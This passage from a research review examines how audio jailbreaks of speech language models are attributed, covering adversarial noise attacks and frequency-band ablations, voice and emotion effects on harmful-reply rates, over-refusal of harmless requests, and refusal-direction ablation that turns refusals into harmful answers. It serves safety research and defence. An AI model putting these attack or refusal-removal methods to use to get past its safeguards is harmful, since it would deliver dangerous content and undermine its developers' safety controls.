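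A study that examined only the jailbreaks it could stop by masking would have the same bias, because it would leave out attacks whose cause is spread through the whole recording or appears in several places.

### When either sound is enough

In one of the earlier examples, either of two words is enough to produce the output, here a harmful reply:

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

Occlusion and gradients give both words a score of zero, yet removing both words stops the harmful reply.

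A deletion test can miss the problem. The output stays at 1 when the researcher removes either word and falls to 0 only when both are gone, so both rankings get the same curve. If the request also contains an irrelevant word c, all rankings get the same curve except those that put c last.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
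| a, c, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| c, a, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The deletion test gives the same score to a map that finds one of the two causes and a map that puts the irrelevant word first. The insertion test can't distinguish finding one cause from finding both, so both tests are needed to tell all three maps apart. ROAR has the same weakness as deletion, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is gone.

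Shapley values rank all three words correctly, giving ½ each to a and b and 0 to c, but muting one word wouldn't halve the risk.

Measuring pairs reveals the redundancy. The joint effect of a and b is −1 here, compared with 4 in the first two-word example, and a negative value means that the words duplicate each other. A three-second request has 75 encoder vectors, so testing every pair takes 2,775 runs in addition to those for single vectors. Testing pairs can still miss the redundancy if a third word is also enough by itself to produce the harmful reply. Removing any two words then leaves the reply unchanged, so every pair measured by removal has a joint effect of zero.

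### What complete scores can't tell

Even a perfectly computed map has limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, have both properties.

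An added hiss illustrates the problem. Its loudness ranges from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the real recording, and the table gives the compliance scores of two models.

| Loudness of the hiss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (real recording) | 1 | 1 |

Because the hiss is the only feature, any complete method must give it a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. That score correctly predicts the effect of removing the hiss entirely. But turning the hiss down by half lowers model A's compliance score to 0.5 and raises model B's to 2, and a defender couldn't tell this from the map.

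Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some possible model has both. Their theorem covers any number of features and makes two main assumptions. First, the feature being scored can vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

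A user who has only the score therefore can't reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Under the theorem, sensitivity plus specificity can't exceed 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The theorem limits what users can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is misleading because Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

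The guarantee concerns the worst case among all possible models, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether small changes to it mattered. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, which have little effect alone, so results could be better for larger units such as words.

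The theorem applies most clearly to audio properties that can vary gradually, such as the loudness of a noise or the energy in a frequency band. It doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or silent, because that feature has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies even to a single model, whereas the conflict between faithfulness and stability in *The Attribution Impossibility* arises from having several equally good models.

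Their own answer is to decide on a concrete question and test it by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, a researcher can try n random values in that range and look for a change in the output. The chance of detecting a change of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If L were 100, the same chance would take about 640 runs, and nobody has established L for a speech language model. Testing many features together also takes far more computation. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, about as many as SPES uses for one recording.

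Many questions about harmful replies are narrower than that. A defender who wants to know whether muting a particular word would stop the reply can mute it and run the model. A map can still help the defender choose which few words or frequency bands to try first.

### Convincing maps and explanations

Fucci and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find a map. To check plausibility, they compared their maps with the times at which a speaker said each word, and found higher scores inside those times than outside them, as a listener would expect. But a faithful map can look different. For the word "years", their models often relied on a number earlier in the transcript, and the audio map was scattered. A neat peak where the speaker said "years" would have been more convincing but probably less accurate.

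Listening tests have the same limitation. In a user study by Paissan and colleagues, people preferred L-MAC's excerpts on average, but a listener can't hear whether the classifier used the sound in an excerpt. Harmful requests make it easier to be misled because people already expect certain words to be responsible. A map that highlights the word "bomb" looks right even if an inaudible noise elsewhere in the audio caused the model to comply.

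Even a faithful and convincing map doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did. Suppose that removing a burst of noise reliably turns a harmful reply into a refusal. The noise may have masked a word that would have triggered the refusal, made the later layers process the request as harmless, or directly made "Sure" more likely as the first token. All three could produce the same map, so a researcher would have to measure the model's internal vectors to tell them apart.

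## Which parts of the sound have been tied to harmful replies?

The most detailed evidence about which parts of a sound lead to harmful replies comes from an attack that adds noise to speech. Chen and colleagues played 520 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio with and without noise from AdvWave-P, an attack that optimises the noise separately for each recording. The attack success rate was 0.8% for the clean recordings and 76.7% with the noise. Earlier researchers had used a model's attention or gradients to identify favoured frequency regions, usually to decide where to put a new signal. Chen and colleagues instead examined which frequencies the attack needed in noise that had already been optimised.

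### Removing one band at a time

They split the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into eight bands of equal width on the mel scale, so the top band is about seven times as wide in hertz as the bottom one. For each request, they removed one band from the noise, added the rest to the clean recording and generated a new reply. GPT-4o-mini then judged the reply.

| Band removed (Hz) | Share of the noise's energy | Attack success rate without the band |
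|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 | 24.2% | 5% |

Removing the highest frequency band cut the attack success rate to 5.4%, a fall of 71 percentage points (95% confidence interval 67 to 75). This suggests that the attack works mainly through those frequencies. If so, a defender could filter them out and speech would still be understandable, as it is over an old telephone line.

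The result also held when Chen and colleagues let the model pick its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Three runs without the top band gave rates of 4% to 11%, and three runs without the bottom band gave 18% to 31%. They also tested all 70 requests on which the noise had succeeded in a second collection. Removing the top band again had the largest effect, and removing the band from 764 to 1,117 Hz again had the smallest.

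But the rest of the table suggests that no single band was responsible. Removing even the least important band cut the rate from 76.7% to 29%, and keeping any one band alone left a rate of 2% or less.

### Frequency or energy?

The top band also holds the most energy. Ranking the bands by energy gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much their removal hurt the attack. Only two neighbouring pairs swap places, so four bands are each one place out. The rank correlation is

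1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (8 × 63) = 0.95

where d is the difference between a band's two ranks and n is the number of bands. A researcher could have predicted the ranking from the noise alone, without running the model on a single masked recording.

More runs of the same experiment wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Chen and colleagues optimised the noise again for 20 requests, from three different starting points for each, and the top band always held the most energy.

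Gradients don't settle the question either. On 50 recordings, the team computed the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the noise and summed the squared values in each band. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from removal. This agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because both rankings also agree with energy. Band width could also explain some of the match, since the sum for a wider band includes more values.

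In a better test, the team redrew the boundaries so that each of the eight bands held about an eighth of the noise's energy. Removing any one band then left an attack success rate between 7% and 16%, and no band clearly stood out any longer. With bands of equal width in hertz, removing any one left a success rate of 30% or less. Llama-3-8B judged the replies in these tests, so small differences from the first table may come from the change of judge.

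Some frequencies may matter more than their energy would suggest. Chen and colleagues point out that the spread from 7% to 16% across bands of equal energy is several standard errors wide. One candidate is the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz. When they cut the spectrum into 16 bands of roughly equal energy, removing this one lowered the rate the most, to 10%. Removing one of the eight larger bands, which hold twice as much energy, had about the same effect.

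This could be a real preference for a narrow range of frequencies. Checking that would require removing random regions of the same size and energy at the same resolution. The team didn't run this control and describes the result as unresolved.

### Solid bands and scattered pieces

Chen and colleagues also tested whether removing a band of the noise has a different effect from removing scattered pieces of it. For each of the eight original bands, they made 20 random selections of scattered pieces, each with the same total energy and the same number of Fourier transform bins as the band.

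Removing the solid band stopped more attacks than removing the scattered pieces in every case, so energy alone can't explain the result. The difference was largest for the low bands, which had looked least important in the first table. It shrank towards the top of the spectrum, where both kinds of removal stopped nearly every attack.

If removing scattered pieces with 24% of the energy does almost as much damage as removing the top band, the fall to 5.4% is weak evidence that the attack depends specifically on the frequencies above 5,600 Hz.

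The low bands are harder to interpret because a solid band differs from scattered pieces in both location and shape, and either could explain the extra damage. Comparing solid bands with one another is a better test of location, and the differences between them were modest when their energies were equal.

The attack is so fragile that controls are difficult to design. In another test, on 50 requests, the team removed random unbroken regions covering half of the mel scale, and the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time on average. Removing the top band left a success rate of about 5%. Both rates are too close to zero to show whether the top band is special.

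### A control that barely moves the noise

One control appears to support the frequency explanation, though it doesn't settle the question. Instead of removing a band, Chen and colleagues turned the whole noise down until it had the same energy as the noise without that band. The attack success rate stayed between 75% and 79%, which could mean that the frequencies matter and the lost energy does not.

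The arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. We can treat the noise as an arrow of length 1 whose squared length is its energy. If a band holds 16% of the energy, slightly more than each of the two bands between 2,554 and 5,396 Hz, its part of the arrow has length √0.16 = 0.40, so removing the band moves the arrow's tip by 0.40.

The remaining noise has 84% of the energy and a length of √0.84 ≈ 0.92. Turning the whole noise down to that length moves the tip by only 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. To move it by 0.40, the researcher would have to turn the noise down to a length of 0.60, which leaves 0.60² = 36% of the energy.

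| Change to the noise | Energy left | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a band with 16% of the energy | 84% | 0.40 |
| Turn everything down to the same energy | 84% | 0.08 |
| Turn everything down to move the same distance | 36% | 0.40 |

No single volume setting can match the effect of removing a band on both the noise's energy and its distance from the original. Removing the real bands moved the noise by 0.27 to 0.49 of its vector length, while turning it down to the same energy moved it by 0.04 to 0.13. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result of turning the noise down only as evidence that the attack still works when the noise is slightly quieter.

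### One finished noise, one model

A frequency band can be necessary for one finished noise but not for the attack in general. In a pilot with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues optimised new noises restricted to certain frequencies.

| Frequencies the new noise could use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| 764–1,117 Hz, the least important band | 0% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz, the top band | 25% |
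| Both of these bands | 40% |
| A random half of the frequencies, scattered | 86% on average |

The top band did better than the least important one, but it's also nearly seven times as wide, so the optimiser had more frequencies to adjust. The random halves did nearly as well as the full attack. A map of one finished noise therefore doesn't show which frequencies a new noise would need.

The positive results come from one attack on one model. LLaMA-Omni's rate of harmful replies was already high for clean speech, so the noise could raise it only slightly. Removing any one of 13 frequency bands lowered the rate by at most 8 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Noises optimised for one model didn't work on the other, so the team couldn't check whether the same frequencies mattered in both. They also tried a quieter and a louder version of the noise on Qwen2-Audio, but those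 attacks often failed when replayed, for reasons they haven't identified.

A real filter couldn't repeat the experiment, because it would receive the speech and noise already mixed. Removing everything below 344 Hz would take out the noise in that range, but also the fundamental frequency of most voices. The audit didn't measure how well the model would understand the remaining speech.

### What is known about the words

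Neither Chen and colleagues nor the benchmark studies below scored the individual words or spectrogram cells of a harmful request and then tested the resulting map for faithfulness. The evidence on wording is much coarser and comes from comparing topics. The first version of Peng and colleagues' benchmark had 50 requests across seven topics, or only about seven per topic. On average over twelve models, plain spoken requests for misinformation succeeded 22% of the time, and violent requests 7%. This comparison shows that content matters, but it doesn't show which part of the sentence a model reacts to, because two topics differ in far more than one word.

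### The same words in another voice

More is known about delivery, because several teams have kept the wording fixed and changed the voice. Their results can be read as a form of attribution. If R(v) is the share of requests that get a harmful reply when a voice v reads them, the score for that voice is

R(v) − R(v₀)

where v₀ is a comparison voice reading the same requests. This is occlusion with the whole delivery as the unit. The result is an average over many requests rather than a map of one recording, and it depends on the choice of v₀, just as other scores depend on their baselines.

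Peng and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the same 50 requests in six English voices. Their early results show how much the choice of voice can matter.

| Voice | Average attack success rate over 12 models |
|---|---|
| US, default | 16.3% |
| US, male | 18.8% |
| US, female | 18.8% |
| British | 16.8% |
| Indian | 19.7% |
| Australian | 20.5% |

The Australian accent raises the attack success rate by 4.2 points over the default US voice and by 1.7 points over the US male voice. The two US voices differ by 2.5 points with no change of accent. The team concluded at the time that accents from outside the US tend to raise the rate, but the table gives little support for this, and the average differences were also small in their later experiment with 246 requests.

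Differences within single models look larger but are based on very few replies. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 4% with the default voice (two of 50 requests) and 14% with the US male voice (seven of 50).

### Emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, making 8,320 recordings. They kept the speaker's characteristics fixed, and at least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording.

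The emotion that most often led to harmful replies, as judged by GPT-4o, varied across the ten models. It was sadness for Qwen2-Audio, anger for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and disgust for Gemini-2.0-flash. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave harmful replies most often to the neutral voice, so every emotion made those two models safer on average.

The choice of attribution target can reverse the result. The team also counted replies that contained no typical phrase of refusal.

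| Model and measure | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B, no refusal phrase | 82.7% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| SALMONN 7B, judged harmful | 34.2% | 22.3% | 28.1% | 21.7% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, no refusal phrase | 5.2% | 23.7% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, judged harmful | 3.3% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

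For SALMONN 7B, the neutral voice has the lowest rate on the first measure and the highest on the second. An angry voice made the model less likely to refuse but also less likely to give harmful content, perhaps because it often failed to follow the angry recordings and gave useless replies. Anger would therefore look like the worst emotion for this model to a researcher who attributed only refusal, but one of the safest if they attributed harmful content instead.

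MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the clearest case of an emotion making a model less safe, because both measures rise with anger. Nearly all of the increase in harmful replies comes from the very angry recordings. The model gave 18 harmful replies to the 520 mildly angry recordings, 19 to the moderately angry ones and 88 to the very angry ones.

Feng and colleagues conclude that most models are least safe at medium intensity, but their figures show this for only five of the ten. Two give the most harmful replies at low intensity, two at high intensity, and one doesn't change. Some of the medium-intensity peaks are also small. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave 12, 18 and 13 harmful replies to sad requests at low, medium and high intensity.

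Emotion changes several acoustic properties of speech at once, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The disgusted recordings last 8.35 seconds on average and the fearful ones 6.98, although the words are the same, so a difference in harmful replies between disgust and fear could come from the pace of the speech. To separate pace from emotion, a researcher would have to change only the speed of a neutral recording.

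Averages can also hide effects. If an angry voice turns 30 refusals into harmful replies and 30 harmful replies into refusals, the rate of harmful replies stays the same even though the voice changed 60 replies. The published rates don't reveal such changes, but counting them in each direction would.

### Safer, or just less able to answer?

A voice that lowers the rate of harmful replies may do so only by making the model refuse all requests more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, varying the delivery while keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these requests in a neutral tone, 44.5% in a happy one and 45.5% in a fearful one. Gemini-2.5 refused slightly more often in a happy tone (68.5%) than in a neutral one (65.8%). Faster speech made Gemini-2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less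 often.

These differences are about as large as many of those for harmful requests. A study would have to play harmful and harmless requests in the same voices to show whether delivery affects how well a model detects danger or only how readily it refuses in general.

A reply may also be harmless only because the model misunderstood the request and answered a different question. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) counts such replies separately. They made up 9.9% of replies from GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight models tested. If a strong accent caused more of these replies, the accent would seem to make the model safer.

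Savoldi and colleagues used recordings of real people, which most of these experiments lack, and found that spoken requests caused more problems than written ones. But their design doesn't isolate the voice, because the two conditions also divide the request differently. In the spoken condition, a person read the harmful content aloud and a typed question followed. In the other condition, the whole request was typed and accompanied by silence or background noise.

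### Many voices, one success

In their comparison of attacks, Feng and colleagues reached a 45.8% success rate by trying 20 versions of each request. That rate is poor evidence about delivery. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English.

The same study included an attack that kept the English recording but edited its tempo, pitch, volume, background noise and other properties. It succeeded for 22.3% of requests, compared with 7.1% without any attack. The attack tried 20 versions of each recording, starting with the unedited one, and only one had to succeed, so the extra versions could only raise the rate. Each edited version also combined several edits, so a success doesn't show which edit was responsible. The team counted how often each property appeared among the successful versions, but they warn that these shares don't measure the effect of any property.

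### Cues that the model ignored

A harmful reply can also result from the model's failure to use something in the sound. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept a harmless sentence fixed and changed who said it, how they said it or what was audible in the background. For example, when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, the model should say that this is a job for a grown-up instead of giving the step-by-step instructions that would be fine for an adult.

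Models often gave the usual answer, even though every test began with a reminder that the right reply might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the models had missed the cue. The most advanced ones could usually identify it when asked directly, and they replied appropriately when the transcript stated it. These models could therefore detect the cue in the audio but didn't use it when replying.

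If a model gave a child harmful instructions that it would also have given an adult, an attribution map would score the child's voice near zero. The map would be faithful, because the voice did not affect the reply. But a defender who looked only for high scores would overlook the voice, the one part of the sound that should have changed the reply.

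## Which parts of the model have been tied to harmful replies?

If a model can tell a child's voice from an adult's but still gives the child the adult's answer, it loses the cue somewhere between the encoder and the reply. An attribution map of the audio can't show where, because it relates only the input to the output. Component attribution scores the parts in between. For refusals, most of this work has looked at directions in the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer.

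Inside the language model, every position in the prompt has its own vector. Each layer adds to that vector and passes on the sum, which researchers call the residual stream. A direction is a vector r of length 1. For any vector h, the dot product h · r is the coordinate of h along r, which measures how far h points in that direction.

### Reading and editing a model's vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors from one layer, for example to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher value than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A high score shows that the layer's vectors differ between the two groups, but not that later layers use the difference, or even that the difference is harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes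 for malicious text requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. Their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, so they had probably learned superficial patterns.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector h from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into token probabilities, softmax(W h), where W is the model's output matrix. Most versions normalise h first. If "Sorry" gets a high probability at layer 20, the vector there already decodes to the likely start of a refusal. The lens can miss information that a layer stores in a form W doesn't decode. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) looked for spoken words inside models trained on sequences that mix speech and text. In one model, the right word was among the lens's top ten candidates at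 some layer 62% of the time, compared with 88% for a probe.

Both tools only read the vectors. Direction ablation edits them by removing one coordinate:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), removing the r direction from h leaves (0, 4). Some researchers then stretch the result to h's original length of 5, giving (0, 5), so that the model doesn't react merely to a shorter vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction at every layer and position largely stopped text chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

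If altering a coordinate at one layer changes the output, the output depended on that coordinate at that layer. If the output doesn't change, other directions may still carry the same information. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal in text models.

Activation patching copies vectors from one run of the model into another. Suppose the refusal margin is 6 for one recording and −2 for an altered version. If copying a layer's vectors from the first run into the second raises the margin to 4, the patch has restored (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 75% of the difference. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says this tests whether a component is enough to rescue the output, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary. *Agentic Large Language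 Models* (2026) says the method provides "rigorous causal proof", but a patch can also fail because it comes too late in the computation, as in one of the experiments below.

### One direction, one layer at a time

Developers usually build a speech language model by attaching audio components to a text model that already refuses harmful requests. Foo and Lee used ablation to find out whether refusals of spoken requests depend on a direction in the audio components or in the text model. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same subject, for example a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it.

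At each layer, they averaged the vectors for the harmful requests and for the harmless ones at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its first output token. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Foo and Lee fitted the direction on ten categories and tested it on 238 pairs from the other four, so that it could not work just by matching particular topics. They removed each layer's own direction at that layer only and measured how far the refusal margin moved. The original work on text models instead removed one direction at every layer.

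| Site in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the fitted direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin, the log-odds of a refusing opener over a compliant one, from 6.85 to −0.25. A refusing opener went from about 940 times as likely as a compliant one to slightly less likely. Removing random directions never moved the margin by more than 0.02. The fitted direction's effect is spread over many layers, and at layer 26 of 28 it is still about half as large as at its peak.

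Adding the layer 16 direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24. In another test, Foo and Lee recorded each harmful request's coordinate at the last position, removed the direction, then added that one number back at every position. This restored 95% of the lost margin. The recovery is partly expected, because this step almost undoes the removal at the last position, but it suggests that the margin hardly depended on the other positions having their own values.

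When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros for 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7, so the projector result doesn't mean that the audio is irrelevant. They had fitted the projector's direction to vectors averaged over the whole recording, which loses the order of the sounds in a word. The test could have missed a mechanism that depends on particular moments or on many directions together.

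They also removed a direction inside the encoder and saw no effect. They treat this result as uninformative because only 2% to 3% of the removed component would have remained after the encoder's final steps even without the removal.

If those 16 recordings started near the average of 6.85, a change of −4.7 means the model still leaned towards refusing when it received no sound. This may be because a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't hear anything" opens with the same tokens as a refusal.

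### Harm, phrasing or refusal?

The harmful requests in this experiment are ordinary commands, while the harmless ones come from a set of templates, so the direction could partly measure how a request is phrased. Foo and Lee fitted it again using naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. The effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still far larger than the new effect at layer 8 (−0.03), so the difference between the layers is better supported than the size of the effect.

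Another control further weakens the link to harm. Foo and Lee fitted directions to the difference between two groups of harmless prompts, using eight splits. Removing these directions moved the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The largest effect is slightly larger in size than the −1.79 from the natural prompts, even though Foo and Lee used no harmful requests to fit that direction. They describe their own direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harmfulness.

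Research on text models gives a reason to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that vectors at the last token of an instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while vectors at the template tokens that follow, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, clustered by whether the model refused. Deleting those template tokens without changing the harmful instructions lowered one Llama 3 model's refusal rate from 96% to 58.9%. Foo and Lee fitted their direction at the end of the prompt, where these text models mainly represent refusal.

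### Decodable at layer 8, needed later

Foo and Lee found that the coordinate along each layer's direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every language-model layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But removing the direction at layer 8 changed the margin by only about −0.10, a seventieth of the effect at layer 16, a difference that probing alone could not have revealed.

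This could happen in at least two ways. The probe may be detecting the template phrasing, which later layers need not use to determine whether the model refuses. Or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. Foo and Lee fitted the direction at the last position but removed it at every position, and the vectors at the audio positions may encode the same distinction along other directions. Attention in later layers could then copy that distinction back to the last position.

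To test for this kind of repair, they removed the directions at all layers from 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, which is 85% of layer 16's effect in the same run. The joint contribution of the early layers is still unclear, because the range includes layer 14, which accounts for −2.51, and layer 15, which has a large effect by itself. Repeating the test on layers 8 to 13 would show how much they contribute.

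Reading a signal and removing it can also give different results for the later layers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how far the vectors of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 point along a refusal direction, and found a sharp rise between layers 20 and 26. It interprets this as the refusal decision "crystallizing" late in the model. In Foo and Lee's experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, however, removal did the most damage around layer 17. The gap may arise because the two studies define their directions differently, or because the signal keeps growing after the model has started to depend on it.

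### From the refusal margin to a harmful answer

Foo and Lee repeated the experiment on four other models, which together with Qwen2.5-Omni cover three families of text model. In all of them, removing a direction in the middle or later layers had a far larger effect than removing one where the audio enters the language model. Removing a direction at that entry point changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, −0.07 in DeSTA2.5 and +0.40 in Ultravox.

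They also let the edited models write full answers, and used a classifier to count how many former refusals became harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Margin before | Change from removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
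| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margin fell by similar amounts in all four models, but the number of harmful answers differed greatly. This may be partly because Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins. Adding the change to the starting margin gives −0.25 for Qwen2.5-Omni, −1.48 for Voxtral, 5.43 for Ultravox and 2.15 for DeSTA2.5. The two positive values would still favour refusal. These sums are rough because the starting margins come from a separate run. They also can't explain why Ultravox gave some harmful answers and DeSTA2.5 gave none, even though DeSTA2.5's estimated margin is closer to zero.

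The fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, gave harmful answers in 24% of cases, but Foo and Lee had fitted its direction to the same 41 requests they tested. The evidence from Voxtral is also weaker than that from the other models, because Voxtral refused too few harmful requests to pass the safety check the team had set in advance.

The first-token margin depends on this direction in every model tested, but the written answer depends heavily on it only in some. Foo and Lee don't claim to have found which layers compute the decision to refuse, because their results only show where the margin relies on the direction.

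### Is decodable risk recognised risk?

Unlike Foo and Lee, who started from requests that a model refuses, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, started from requests that had already drawn an unsafe reply. They studied six speech language models, including Qwen2-Audio, and asked whether jailbreaks succeed because the model doesn't detect the harmful intent or because it detects the intent but fails to refuse.

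Liao and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to separate the successful jailbreaks from harmless requests. They also used the logit lens to add up the probabilities of tokens that begin refusals, averaged over the whole reply. The probes separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and later layers, while the refusal probability stayed near zero throughout. They call this the "risk-to-refusal gap" and built a defence on it.

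The refusal curve is low partly because of how the team chose the recordings. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output probabilities, so a model that has just complied must show a low probability of refusing there. Averaging also lowers the curve. If a 100-token reply opens with "Sorry" at a probability of 1 and contains no refusal opener after that, its average is 0.01. The curve rose sharply once the team added their defence, so the measure can detect refusals.

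*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in tasks unrelated to safety. Three speech language models were asked to identify a speaker's gender, language or emotion, or the animal making a sound. When a model answered wrongly, the correct label was often easier to read in its middle layers than at the end. The drop at the end again follows from selecting wrong answers, but that selection doesn't explain why the label was readable in the middle layers. This suggests that models can lose information on the way to the output even when no jailbreak is involved.

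A harder problem is that the probe curve may reflect recording style rather than danger. The jailbreaks came from benchmarks that include distorted audio, other languages and conversations between several speakers, whereas the team trained the defence using harmless instructions read by a speech synthesiser. If the probes learned from similar recordings, they could separate the groups by style alone. Chen and colleagues found this problem when they audited a noise attack. A classifier given only the input sound detected the attack as well as probes inside the model did.

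A probe's ability to detect dangerous content doesn't show that the model recognises the danger, in the sense that something later in the model responds to it. Layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni is a clear counterexample to inferring recognition from detection. To test recognition, a researcher could strengthen the probe's direction at one layer in a jailbroken run and see whether the refusal comes back. They could also remove the direction from a run that ended in a refusal. Liao and colleagues did neither. The success of their defence isn't evidence of recognition either, because it trains new components to produce refusals, which could work even if the original model never used the signal.

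The evidence from text models is better. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that pushing vectors along a harmfulness direction and along a refusal direction had opposite effects on a specially designed task, so later layers respond to the two differently. According to *Minionese*, the same research found that a model can keep an internal signal of harm under a jailbreak that suppresses its refusal. Liao and colleagues describe this same situation, but results from text jailbreaks don't establish that audio jailbreaks work the same way.

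The closest test on speech concerns tone of voice. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) gave four models recordings of the same words spoken with different intonation or emotion, and asked which they heard. They compared these answers with the ones the models gave when a transcript stated the tone. The correct category could be read from the models' late layers in eight of eleven combinations of model and task. In seven of the eleven, the models still did worse with the audio than with the written cue.

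Peng and Nuchged then edited the vectors at the layer where the category was most readable, by adding a direction or by patching in the vector from a matching recording. Every edit moved the answers as they had predicted, so the later layers can respond to this kind of signal. But the edits pushed the model towards one answer in general instead of selectively restoring the correct one. If a similar edit brought back a refusal, it could have restored recognition or simply made the model refuse more. The researcher would have to make the same edit on harmless requests to find out which.

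### Following the noise through the layers

The audit by Chen and colleagues is one of the few attempts to connect the parts of the sound that matter to the parts of the model that matter. They removed one frequency band at a time from the noise used to attack Qwen2-Audio and recorded how often the attack then failed. They also measured how far each removal moved the model's vectors at every layer, averaged over the audio positions.

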